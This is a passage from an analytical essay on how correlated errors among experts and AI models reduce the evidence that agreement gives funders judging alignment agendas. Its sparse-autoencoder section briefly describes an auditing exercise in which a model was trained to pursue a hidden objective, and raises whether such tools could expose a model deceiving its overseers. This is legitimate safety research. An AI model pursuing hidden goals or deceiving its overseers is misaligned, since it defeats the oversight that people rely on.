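That paper credits the political scientist Krishna Ladha (1992) with working out when a majority of correlated voters still does better than the average voter. The conditions depend on the voters' average competence and overall dependence. A standard probability inequality shows roughly how low the correlation must be to guarantee a result like this. If a funder knows only that each judge is right 60% of the time and how correlated the judges are, the majority of a very large group is sure to do at least as well as a single judge only if the correlation is below about 0.03. For judges who are right 80% of the time, the limit is about 0.14. Majorities often do better than single judges at higher correlations too, but the funder then needs a reason other than the correlation to expect it.

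Ladha also showed that negative dependence between groups can make the majority more accurate, even if some voters are poorly informed. This supports consulting an opposing camp even if its members are individually somewhat less reliable.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a modest theorem of the kind described earlier, in which larger groups do better but remain fallible. They add that deliberation and education matter under their theorem, whereas the classical version makes them seem unnecessary because a large enough group is sure to succeed. A funder may therefore be able to raise the limit on what any group of experts can know by paying for a better experiment, but not by polling more experts.

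### Measuring shared errors

Calculating ρ requires knowing how wrong each expert was, so the panel must answer some questions whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. Researchers who study expert judgment call these seed questions and ask them alongside the questions they care about.

In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) scored each expert +1 on a seed question if their middle estimate was too high and −1 if it was too low, then calculated how strongly the experts' scores were correlated. The average correlation was 0.55 among eight experts on how released material disperses, who answered 23 seed questions in a nuclear safety study, and 0.32 among five investment managers who forecast office rents. By the formula, the eight experts were worth about 1.6 independent opinions and the five managers about 2.2.

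Kallen and Cooke tested panels from 28 studies and could reject independence in only about half of the panels. But most of the other panels had answered few seed questions, so many of the tests may have had too little data to detect a real correlation. With ten questions, a measured correlation of 0.4 between two experts has a standard error of nearly 0.3.

A larger and more recent estimate comes from Cooke's *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), which analysed 40 panels with 698 experts and 586 seed questions. Cooke recorded where the true value fell within each expert's stated range of uncertainty, and found an average correlation between experts of 0.39. He describes this as a moderate tendency to cluster, but at that correlation ten experts are worth only 2.2 independent opinions, and a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6.

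A much higher figure, 0.67, comes from a reanalysis of 45 studies from Delft University of Technology, but it applies to the most similar pair of experts in each study rather than a typical pair. The original paper, *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017), found that correlations between experts were more common than correlations between one expert's errors on different questions. A later chapter by Wilson and Malcolm Farrow, in *Elicitation* (Dias, Morton and Quigley, 2018), reports that at least one pair of experts had an error correlation above 0.67 in 93% of the studies and above 0.95 in 73%.

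Two experts' errors can look highly correlated by chance. One of the 45 studies had eight seed questions and ten experts, who make 45 pairs. If their errors were unrelated and normally distributed, each pair would still have about a 3.5% chance of a measured correlation above 0.67, so one or two such pairs would be normal. Chance does not explain the many pairs above 0.95 as easily, but outliers might. Cooke found that experts' percentage errors include a few enormous ones, and if two experts are both wildly wrong about the same question, that question alone can push their correlation close to 1. A funder who treated 0.67 as typical would therefore probably discount agreement too much.

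Wilson found that modelling these correlations improved forecasts in the studies that had them. But Wilson's chapter with Farrow describes a failure in a study of space debris, where at least one pair of experts was very highly correlated. A standard model that assumes normal errors produced ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, but they contained it about 6% of the time.

For example, suppose two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.95, and one expert's variance is 1 while the other's is 10. The model gives the worse expert a negative weight, which uses their answer to cancel some of the better expert's errors. The combined variance is then about 0.2, the same as averaging five independent opinions as good as the better expert's. This would be correct if the funder knew the correlation and the variances exactly, but a funder can't learn them exactly from a dozen seed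 questions. The formula with a single ρ avoids this failure because it treats all the experts alike.

Correlations also miss any error that stays constant. Kallen and Cooke note that an expert whose estimates are always on the same side of the truth has no variation to correlate. If every alignment researcher overrates every agenda by the same amount, their average will be too optimistic by that amount. Their other errors may still be unrelated, and the group's effective number may still be high.

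### Agreement in opinions is not agreement in errors

Without seed questions, an analyst might use the correlation between the opinions themselves. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists several such figures. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell in a year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. In other studies, correlations between experts were 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

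Putting these figures straight into the formula for *m* would be a mistake, because competent judges' opinions are correlated even when their errors are independent. Cooke gives the example of volcanologists, whose estimates of an eruption's volume in cubic metres will all be large numbers whether or not they share any errors.

Suppose the true merits of a set of agendas have a variance of 3, and each expert's ratings equal the true merits plus an independent error with a variance of 1. Any two experts' ratings will then have a correlation of 3/4. Someone who mistook this for ρ, the correlation between their errors, would conclude that ten experts are worth 1.3 independent opinions, when they are actually worth ten because their errors are independent.

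The same correlation of 0.75 could also arise if experts favoured the same agendas for reasons unrelated to merit. We cannot distinguish these two cases using surveys of alignment researchers, because nobody knows the agendas' true merits. AE Studio's finding that respondents could predict their colleagues' favourite agendas therefore does not measure ρ, although it is a good reason to ask where the shared favourites came from.

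### Choosing a range for ρ

Alignment agendas have no settled outcomes, so nobody can calculate ρ for the question a funder cares about. A funder could put seed questions to alignment researchers about related matters, such as the results of experiments that will finish within a year. But researchers might share more errors about AI systems that do not exist yet than about next year's experiments, because they have to rely more on common assumptions. (Errors are much easier to compare between AI models, which can answer thousands of test questions.)

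A funder can also roughly estimate ρ by asking how much experts defer. Theorists often model dependence as the influence of an opinion leader, and *Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) translates that influence into correlation coefficients. In a simple version, each expert follows the leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently, and everyone, including the leader, is equally accurate. The leader makes two experts' errors correlated only when both follow, so the correlation is the square of that probability. Experts who follow the leader half the time have a correlation of 0.25, while a correlation of 0.6 would require them to follow about 77% of the time.

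None of these methods gives a precise value, so it is better to try several. Here are the results for ten experts who all favour the agenda, each with a ratio of 2, starting from 20%:

| ρ | Effective number of opinions | Funder's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 37% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |

Panels in other fields averaged 0.32, 0.39 and 0.55, so 0.3 to 0.6 is a sensible range to try first. These values put the estimate between 42% and 62%. Panels on volcanoes and office rents are only a loose guide to alignment research, and a group from a single camp probably needs a value near 0.6 or higher. But even 62% is well below the near-certainty that a simple count of ten experts would give.

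Working backwards from the decision may be easier. Suppose the funder will support the agenda only if it is more likely than not to work. The odds then have to rise from 0.25 to 1, which takes a combined ratio of 4, or two effective opinions. Ten experts are worth at least two opinions if ρ is no higher than 0.44, so the funder only has to judge whether ρ is plausibly below 0.44 for these ten people. If ρ is above 0.5, no number of further endorsements from similar people would be enough, and the funder should look for a different kind of evidence.

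Unanimity is itself a reason to favour the higher estimates of how often experts copy each other. In the earlier example of copying, all ten experts are nearly six times as likely to endorse an agenda if they copy on 60% of agendas as if they copy on 10%. A funder who first thought these two rates equally likely should give the higher one a probability of about 85% after hearing all ten endorse it.

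### When what experts share is good evidence

Discounting opinions that rest on shared information may seem to penalize experts for having read the same excellent paper. In *Combining Overlapping Information*, Clemen (1987) studied experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information, and reported that this dependence can have surprising effects on what a decision maker should believe.

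The effective number of opinions measures how many times to count an opinion, not how good that opinion is. Suppose ten experts have all read the same decisive experiment, which has a likelihood ratio of 20, and have no other evidence. Together they count as one opinion, but that opinion raises a funder's estimate from 20% to 83%. Ten fully independent experts with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would raise it only to 61%. The funder should prefer the first group, and should not treat a low effective number as a criticism of the experts.

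The formula can still be too harsh on experts who combine shared evidence with evidence of their own. Suppose each expert's ratio of 2 is the product of a shared demonstration worth 1.6 and a private experiment worth 1.25, and that the private experiments are independent given the truth. The right calculation counts the demonstration once and every private experiment separately:

combined ratio = 1.6 × 1.25^10 ≈ 14.9

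This raises the estimate from 20% to 79%. The estimate would be 33% if the experts shared all of their evidence and 99.6% if they shared none. In all three cases, the funder would hear ten people each report a ratio of 2.

*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models this problem by treating each expert's belief as a sum of small pieces of information, some of which other experts also have. Listeners who hear only the belief learn the total, but if the expert also explains it, they learn the pieces and can add only those they haven't already counted. In the model, explanations let a group learn faster and ultimately know more than it could from beliefs alone.

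In practice, an expert may not be able to separate the effect of a private experiment from that of a famous demonstration, but even a rough division is useful. If the ten experts can show that each ran their own experiment, the funder can assess those experiments directly instead of guessing a single ρ for the whole group.

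## What earlier agreement among AI researchers turned out to be worth

AI researchers' forecasts are a better guide to alignment researchers' errors than forecasts by expert panels on volcanoes or office rents. AI researchers have answered large surveys about the future of their field since 2016, and some of the outcomes are now known.

### A problem that was due in 2050

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Each respondent estimated when four of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI, so each task drew about 250 answers. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues turned every answer into a probability curve over future years, averaged the curves for each task,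 and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

Respondents gave the latest date for solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. They gave this even odds of happening within 27 years, or by about 2050.

It took about three. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to Navier-Stokes, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, as the blog Computational Complexity reported in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This kind of agreement deserves to count because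 the proof was accepted by several proof checkers, which different people wrote in different programming languages and which are therefore unlikely to share a bug.

However, the survey required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent months guiding the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts this with 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof alone therefore doesn't meet the survey's condition. But the forecast still had 24 years to run, and working without expert guidance is a small part of what respondents expected AI to be unable to do.

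The survey's other long-range forecast about mathematics also looks much too late. Respondents gave even odds that by about 2045 AI would routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals. OpenAI's 377 results suggest that AI is well ahead of that forecast in proving theorems, though they don't show that it chose which ones to prove.

Other forecasts were more accurate. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of doing each of two tasks without help by 2028: building a website that handles payments, and downloading and fine-tuning an open language model. Coding agents can now do both, so these forecasts were about right or slightly late. Respondents also expected that AI would not be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house until about 2040, and nothing so far contradicts that.

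### Did the misses run in one direction?

A fair test of whether AI researchers underestimate AI has to use a whole set of forecasts, including those for tasks that AI was expected to have done by now and hasn't. Looking only at tasks that AI has already done is bound to make researchers seem to underestimate it, because in December 2026 a forecast of 2050 can be shown to have been too late but can't yet be shown to have been too early.

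*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, at high-school essays by 2026 and at driving a truck by 2027. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* (2023), a post by a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, compared the forecasts for 32 of the survey's narrower tasks with AI's progress by February 2023. The forecasts implied, by the author's estimate, that AI should have achieved about nine of these tasks by then, and it had achieved ten.

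That looks like a clear success for the experts, but the individual tasks are less flattering:

| What the median respondent expected by early 2023 | Tasks | Achieved | The surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds or better | 8 | 4 | Not achieved: winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry |
| Less than even odds | 24 | 6 | Achieved: making video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering unsettled questions, explaining game moves |

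The researchers expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language, code and video, and the errors cancelled in the total. That doesn't help a funder, who has to choose between research directions. Someone who used the 2016 forecasts to decide whether robots or language models would advance faster would have overestimated robots relative to language models.

The experts' ordering of the tasks still contained some information. The post uses a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. The experts scored 0.21. Randomly shuffling their dates among the tasks gave 0.31, and saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The experts' score would also have been worse if every date had been 1.5 times more distant (0.26) or 1.5 times nearer (0.29).

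These scores depend on judgment calls. The author changed two verdicts after readers objected, and counted high-school essays as not achieved because there was little evidence that ChatGPT's essays earned high marks. The opposite verdict on essays would have worsened the experts' score to 0.24, barely better than saying 50% every time. The failure at Angry Birds may also be weak evidence about what AI can do, since no leading lab seems to have tried very hard.

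One commenter doing a similar analysis had also found the 2016 experts well calibrated, but then looked at the 2022 survey. Its respondents had expected AI to take about five years to do several tasks that ChatGPT did a few months later, and at least one that AI had clearly done already. The commenter thought this suggested that the earlier success was luck. The author agreed that many of the 2022 forecasts looked bad. A result in the later journal version of the 2023 survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, fits this criticism. Of the 18 tasks it compared with the 2016 survey, the more recent respondents gave later dates for 15, just as language models were beginning to improve quickly.

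### Different training, similar errors

If researchers from different backgrounds make different mistakes, a funder can reduce error by asking several groups. The 2023 survey shows how little a funder gains by asking more groups within machine learning. The 2022 survey covered authors from two conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. On 33 of 38 questions, the dates from the original two conferences and from the new venues differed by less than half a year. For publishable theorems, the gap was less than a month on a forecast of 22 years. Two groups that give the same answer have the same error, so asking the second group doesn't reduce it.

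Where respondents studied made more difference. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected AI to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. Nobody knows yet which group is closer, but because their forecasts differ, they can't both be wrong in the same direction by the same amount.

The wording of the question made even more difference. Half of the respondents named the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. Each half contained more than 800 people. Adding respondents makes an average more precise but doesn't remove an error caused by the wording, because everyone who reads the same question is exposed to it. Grace and colleagues note that their own margin of error shrank between 2022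 and 2023 because more people answered, not because the forecasts had converged.

A better test needs groups that learned to forecast in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions on many subjects. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

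By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* For four questions about AI, the table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
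|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred on all four, despite their different training. Averaging their forecasts would not have helped much. For the Olympiad, the average is about 5%, which is worse than the experts' figure alone.

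Across all 38 questions, though, the domain experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and the small differences were not statistically significant. On green technology, the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on green technology, where it was slow.

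A funder should also count the misses on the four AI questions as perhaps one or two failures, because a single mistake, expecting language models to improve more slowly than they did, would produce all four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four outcomes gives 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives 1 in 500. But multiplying assumes that the misses were independent, and misses can depend on each other just as opinions can.

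Some forecasts were correct. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so the participants did not all make the same errors on everything. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast did not beat the trend rule either.

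### The same surprise, a year ahead

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI every month since summer 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes the second round, which ran from August to September and included 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

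The experts put the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to a summary by Bazir. This condition is much looser than the one in the 2023 survey, and AI could meet it even with months of human guidance.

OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes solution about a year after the panel answered. If the experts' 20% was spread evenly over the period to 2030, they gave a solution that soon about a 4% chance. One such surprise is weak evidence against a panel, but the Olympiad result and the 2023 survey point in the same direction. More than half of the experts were economists or policy researchers, so a broader range of backgrounds did not prevent the surprise.

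Most of the panel's forecasts can't be scored yet. Its eighth round repeated a question from the first about AI's effect on society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also covers when AI will match people's general abilities. For now, the panel mostly records how experts change their minds.

### Why a wrong date is only indirect evidence

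A researcher who was wrong by two decades about when AI would reach a milestone in mathematics could still be right that debate will work better than interpretability, because forecasting a date requires judging how fast the whole field will move, including how much companies will spend, while comparing two agendas requires judging how the methods work. In addition, most respondents to the 2023 survey work on AI in general, not on alignment.

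Assessing an agenda requires both kinds of judgment when its value depends on when powerful AI arrives. If nearly all experts expect powerful AI later than it arrives, they will overrate agendas that need fifteen years of theory and underrate those that could produce results in two. Researchers who disagree about the theory could still share this error. A funder can partly correct for it by asking experts to rate an agenda under several assumed arrival dates instead of whatever date each has in mind.

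The tournament provided no evidence that people with good short-range records can also be trusted on long-range questions. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks, and none of the correlations were statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not noticeably more or less worried than the rest. A funder therefore can't use participants' accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks to decide which camp is right about the dangers that alignment agendas are meant to address.

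### Four teams and one method

Sparse autoencoders provide a more direct test, because here researchers agreed about a method and later tried it on practical tasks.

A language model represents a piece of text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated things. A widely held explanation is that the model stores more concepts than it has numbers, so the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites each list *x* as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary of "features". In its simplest version, training minimises

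‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where *x̂* is the list rebuilt from the features. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. If the method works, each feature responds to one recognisable thing.

Several teams reported that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in language models. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, a group of mostly independent researchers, used them on small open models and found features that were easier to interpret than those from other methods. In October, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* split 512 neurons of a tiny model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate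 Bridge. OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models.

These teams were independent in that they trained their own autoencoders on different models, so a programming error or an odd model at one lab could not have produced the results at the others. But they shared the idea of overlapping concepts, which Anthropic researchers had set out in detail in 2022, and they read each other's papers. Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, had previously worked at Anthropic. The later teams chose the method partly because the earlier ones had succeeded with it, so the number of labs working on it was not independent evidence of its importance.

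They also measured success in the same way, by looking at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and asking whether a person or a language model can describe what those texts have in common. In 2025 Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The features scored about as well on automated measures of interpretability as those from trained networks. So a high score does not show that a feature reflects something the model has learned, and this weakness affected every team that relied on such scores.

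The reports were even weaker evidence for a second claim, that the method would help with safety. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of reporting readable features if the method can find them and a 30% chance if it can't. Four independent reports then multiply the odds by 3 four times, which raises a funder's estimate that the method finds features from 20% to 95%. Suppose also that the team has a 90% chance of reporting readable features if the method will help with safety and an 80% chance if it won't, because a method can find features that have no practical use. The same four reports then raise the estimate that it will help from 20% to only 29%. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two claims does not depend on their exact values.

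### What happened when the teams tried to use it

In March 2025 the DeepMind team published the negative results that Arb Research's survey lists. It had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that did not appear in the training data. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoders' features did worse than linear probes, an older technique that needs less computation and takes a weighted sum of the activations directly. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them, but kept them as one tool among others.

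Like an enthusiast's doubts, this result deserves more weight than one team's opinion usually would, because the team had invested heavily in the method.

The negative results need the same check for shared sources as the positive ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two techniques on 113 datasets in early 2025 and found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders, even when data were scarce or labels were unreliable. But Nanda and another member of the DeepMind team co-wrote the paper, so this is partly the same group reporting twice. AxBench, a more independent benchmark mostly from researchers at Stanford, found that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders both at detecting concepts and at steering what a model writes.

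All three tests concerned concepts that the researchers could already name. Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that their main use is to find things nobody thought to look for, where a probe can't be trained because there are no labelled examples. Some evidence for this comes from March 2025, when Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that helped. But searching the training data and questioning the model also gave useful clues, so the exercise does not show that the autoencoders were necessary. Anthropic has since used such features in its safety testing, for example to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

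As of 2026, the method is therefore a reasonable way to explore a model, but the case that it is the best detector of known dangers is weak. It is still unclear whether it could expose a model that was trying to deceive its overseers.

The experts were partly right about this. O'Brien and colleagues collected most of their answers before DeepMind published its results, and their respondents were already split on taking networks apart, though not on checking and applying the methods. This may be luck, since each area had only about seven raters. Still, a funder who had asked about the two separately would have found doubt where it was warranted, while one who asked only about "interpretability", as AE Studio did, would have heard mostly approval.

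## AI models as extra judges

A funder can now get another opinion on an agenda from a language model within a minute, and ten more from other models soon after. Many researchers already use models for this kind of work. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security had Claude Opus 4.6 write most of the report on their February 2026 survey, then checked its claims by hand. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of reviewers for ICML, a large machine learning conference. Of the reviewers who were allowed limited help from a language model, 91.5% said they had used one.

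A model's opinion can add less evidence than it seems to, because the model may share its errors with other models or repeat what one camp of human researchers has written. Models can also make human opinions less independent if many experts consult the same model before they answer.

### Wrong answers in common

Shared errors are easiest to measure on exam questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

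Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other than weak ones did, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so their raw agreement is misleading. The adjusted measure is

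similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

When AI models marked other models' exam answers, they gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. A model that rates research proposals might favour those written with the help of a similar model, though we can't tell from exam answers how large this effect would be.

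### What the next model adds

Three studies used the formula given earlier to measure the effective number of opinions in a group of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small open models to Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities.

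| Judges | Study | Average error correlation | Effective number of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 answers from one small model | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt | Hossain and colleagues | 0.18 | 3.8 |

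In Kohli's study, five AI judges were equivalent to about 2.0 independent opinions, and the other four added only 0.2. The majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two further sets of questions, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 main questions, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. However, the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so the models may have been right in some of these cases.

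Fortuna and Bertalanič show why asking one model repeatedly improves accuracy so little. A model's answers to a Fermi question cluster around a value that is usually wrong, and averaging removes only the scatter around that value. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had scattered around the truth, averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74%.

Letting copies of a model discuss the question didn't solve this. After five copies had seen each other's answers and revised their own twice, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but their average was almost as wrong as before. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) similarly found that discussion among three copies of a model was no more accurate than averaging their separate answers. A funder who lets copies of one model debate an agenda until they agree will therefore see more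 agreement without getting better evidence.

Combining different models helped somewhat more than combining copies of one model. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, and a mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. They used small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the exact figures may not apply to the best current models.

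The three frontier models in the table come from different companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 20% chance of working, and a favourable opinion from any one of these models has a likelihood ratio of 2. One model's support raises the estimate to 33%. Support from all three raises it to 40%, but would raise it to 67% if their errors were independent.

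The small open models have the highest effective number in the table, but they are much worse judges than the frontier models. They were right about 63% of the time (a likelihood ratio of 1.7), compared with about 92% for the frontier models (a ratio of 11.5). By the formula, ten unanimous answers from the small models have a combined ratio of about 7, so they are weaker evidence than one frontier model's answer.

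Small and frontier models share few errors, so Hossain and colleagues also tried combining them. On the comparisons where frontier models were right 92% of the time, a majority of six frontier and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models in the table. On a set of safety comparisons, where those three were less accurate, the mixed group was right 71.3% of the time and the three were right 68.0% of the time. Mixing is therefore most useful when no model is clearly the best judge. This may be true of alignment agendas, since nobody can yet check how well any model judges them.

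### Rating research proposals

Judging an agenda is more like judging a grant proposal than answering an exam question. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six open models score 2,267 proposals to two UK research councils and compared the scores with those of the human experts. The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose scores they averaged over ten differently worded prompts.

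| Human experts | Correlation with each other | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reviewers | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Members of the funding panel | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The model agreed with a typical reviewer almost as well as another reviewer did. Its agreement was much lower than the panel members', but they had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so some of their agreement came from shared information. The model had also seen only two sections of each proposal.

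Like surveys of alignment researchers, these correlations measure agreement, not accuracy. Even judged by agreement, the model is weak evidence. If a funder used it to choose the better of two proposals, the choice would match the reviewers' average ranking 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Models may agree with each other more than with experts. Sandström (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, tested several models on Swedish medical proposals from 1994. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with each other and 0.22 with the experts' average score. But the human reviewers agreed with each other more closely than the models did, at about 0.6.

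*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found that, for papers in *Nature* and related journals, AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped more with each other than human reviewers' did. A second AI reviewer is therefore likely to add fewer new criticisms than a second human would.

### Repeating one camp's writing

Language models learn from text, and some alignment camps publish far more of it than others. Researchers who post long arguments on public forums give a model much more to learn from than those who mostly write internal company documents. If a funder asks a model whether debate research should get the next $10 million, the model's answer may largely repeat the views of whichever camp has published the most.

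The studies of exam answers and grant proposals did not test for this, so its size is unknown. Suppose again that errors have a correlation of 0.6 within a camp and 0.1 between camps. Four experts, one from each of four camps, are together worth 3.1 independent opinions. If the funder adds three models that all behave like members of just one of these camps and takes a simple average of the seven answers, the group is worth only 2.8. The average gets worse because one camp now has four of the seven votes.

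A funder could check whether a model is copying one camp's views by having it rate several agendas and comparing its ratings with private ratings from each camp. A close match with one camp would be a warning but not proof, because both might be responding to the same good arguments. It would be more revealing to ask the model seed questions that the camp got wrong and whose answers came out after the model's training ended, since a model that repeats the camp's views should repeat its mistakes too.

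### Experts who consult the same model

Ten experts who ask the same model about an agenda are much like ten experts who read the same demonstration. Each may become a better judge, but the group may become less informative. For example, suppose that consulting a model raises each expert's likelihood ratio from 2 to 2.5, but also raises the correlation between their errors from 0.3 to 0.6. If all ten favour the agenda, their combined ratio falls from 6.5 to 4.2, and a funder who started at 20% should end at 51% instead of 62%.

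Peer reviews have recently become more alike. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a language model to list the problems that each reviewer of a paper had raised, then divided the number that two reviewers shared by the length of the shorter list. At ICLR, another large machine learning conference, this overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Each reviewer raised about as many problems as before, but a third review added 5.5 problems that the other two had not raised, down from 6.1 a year earlier.

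Gusev also ran an AI-text detector on the reviews. In the 2026 and 2027 data, two flagged reviews overlapped by 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording explains only part of this gap, because having a model rewrite older human reviews raised their overlap by less than one point.

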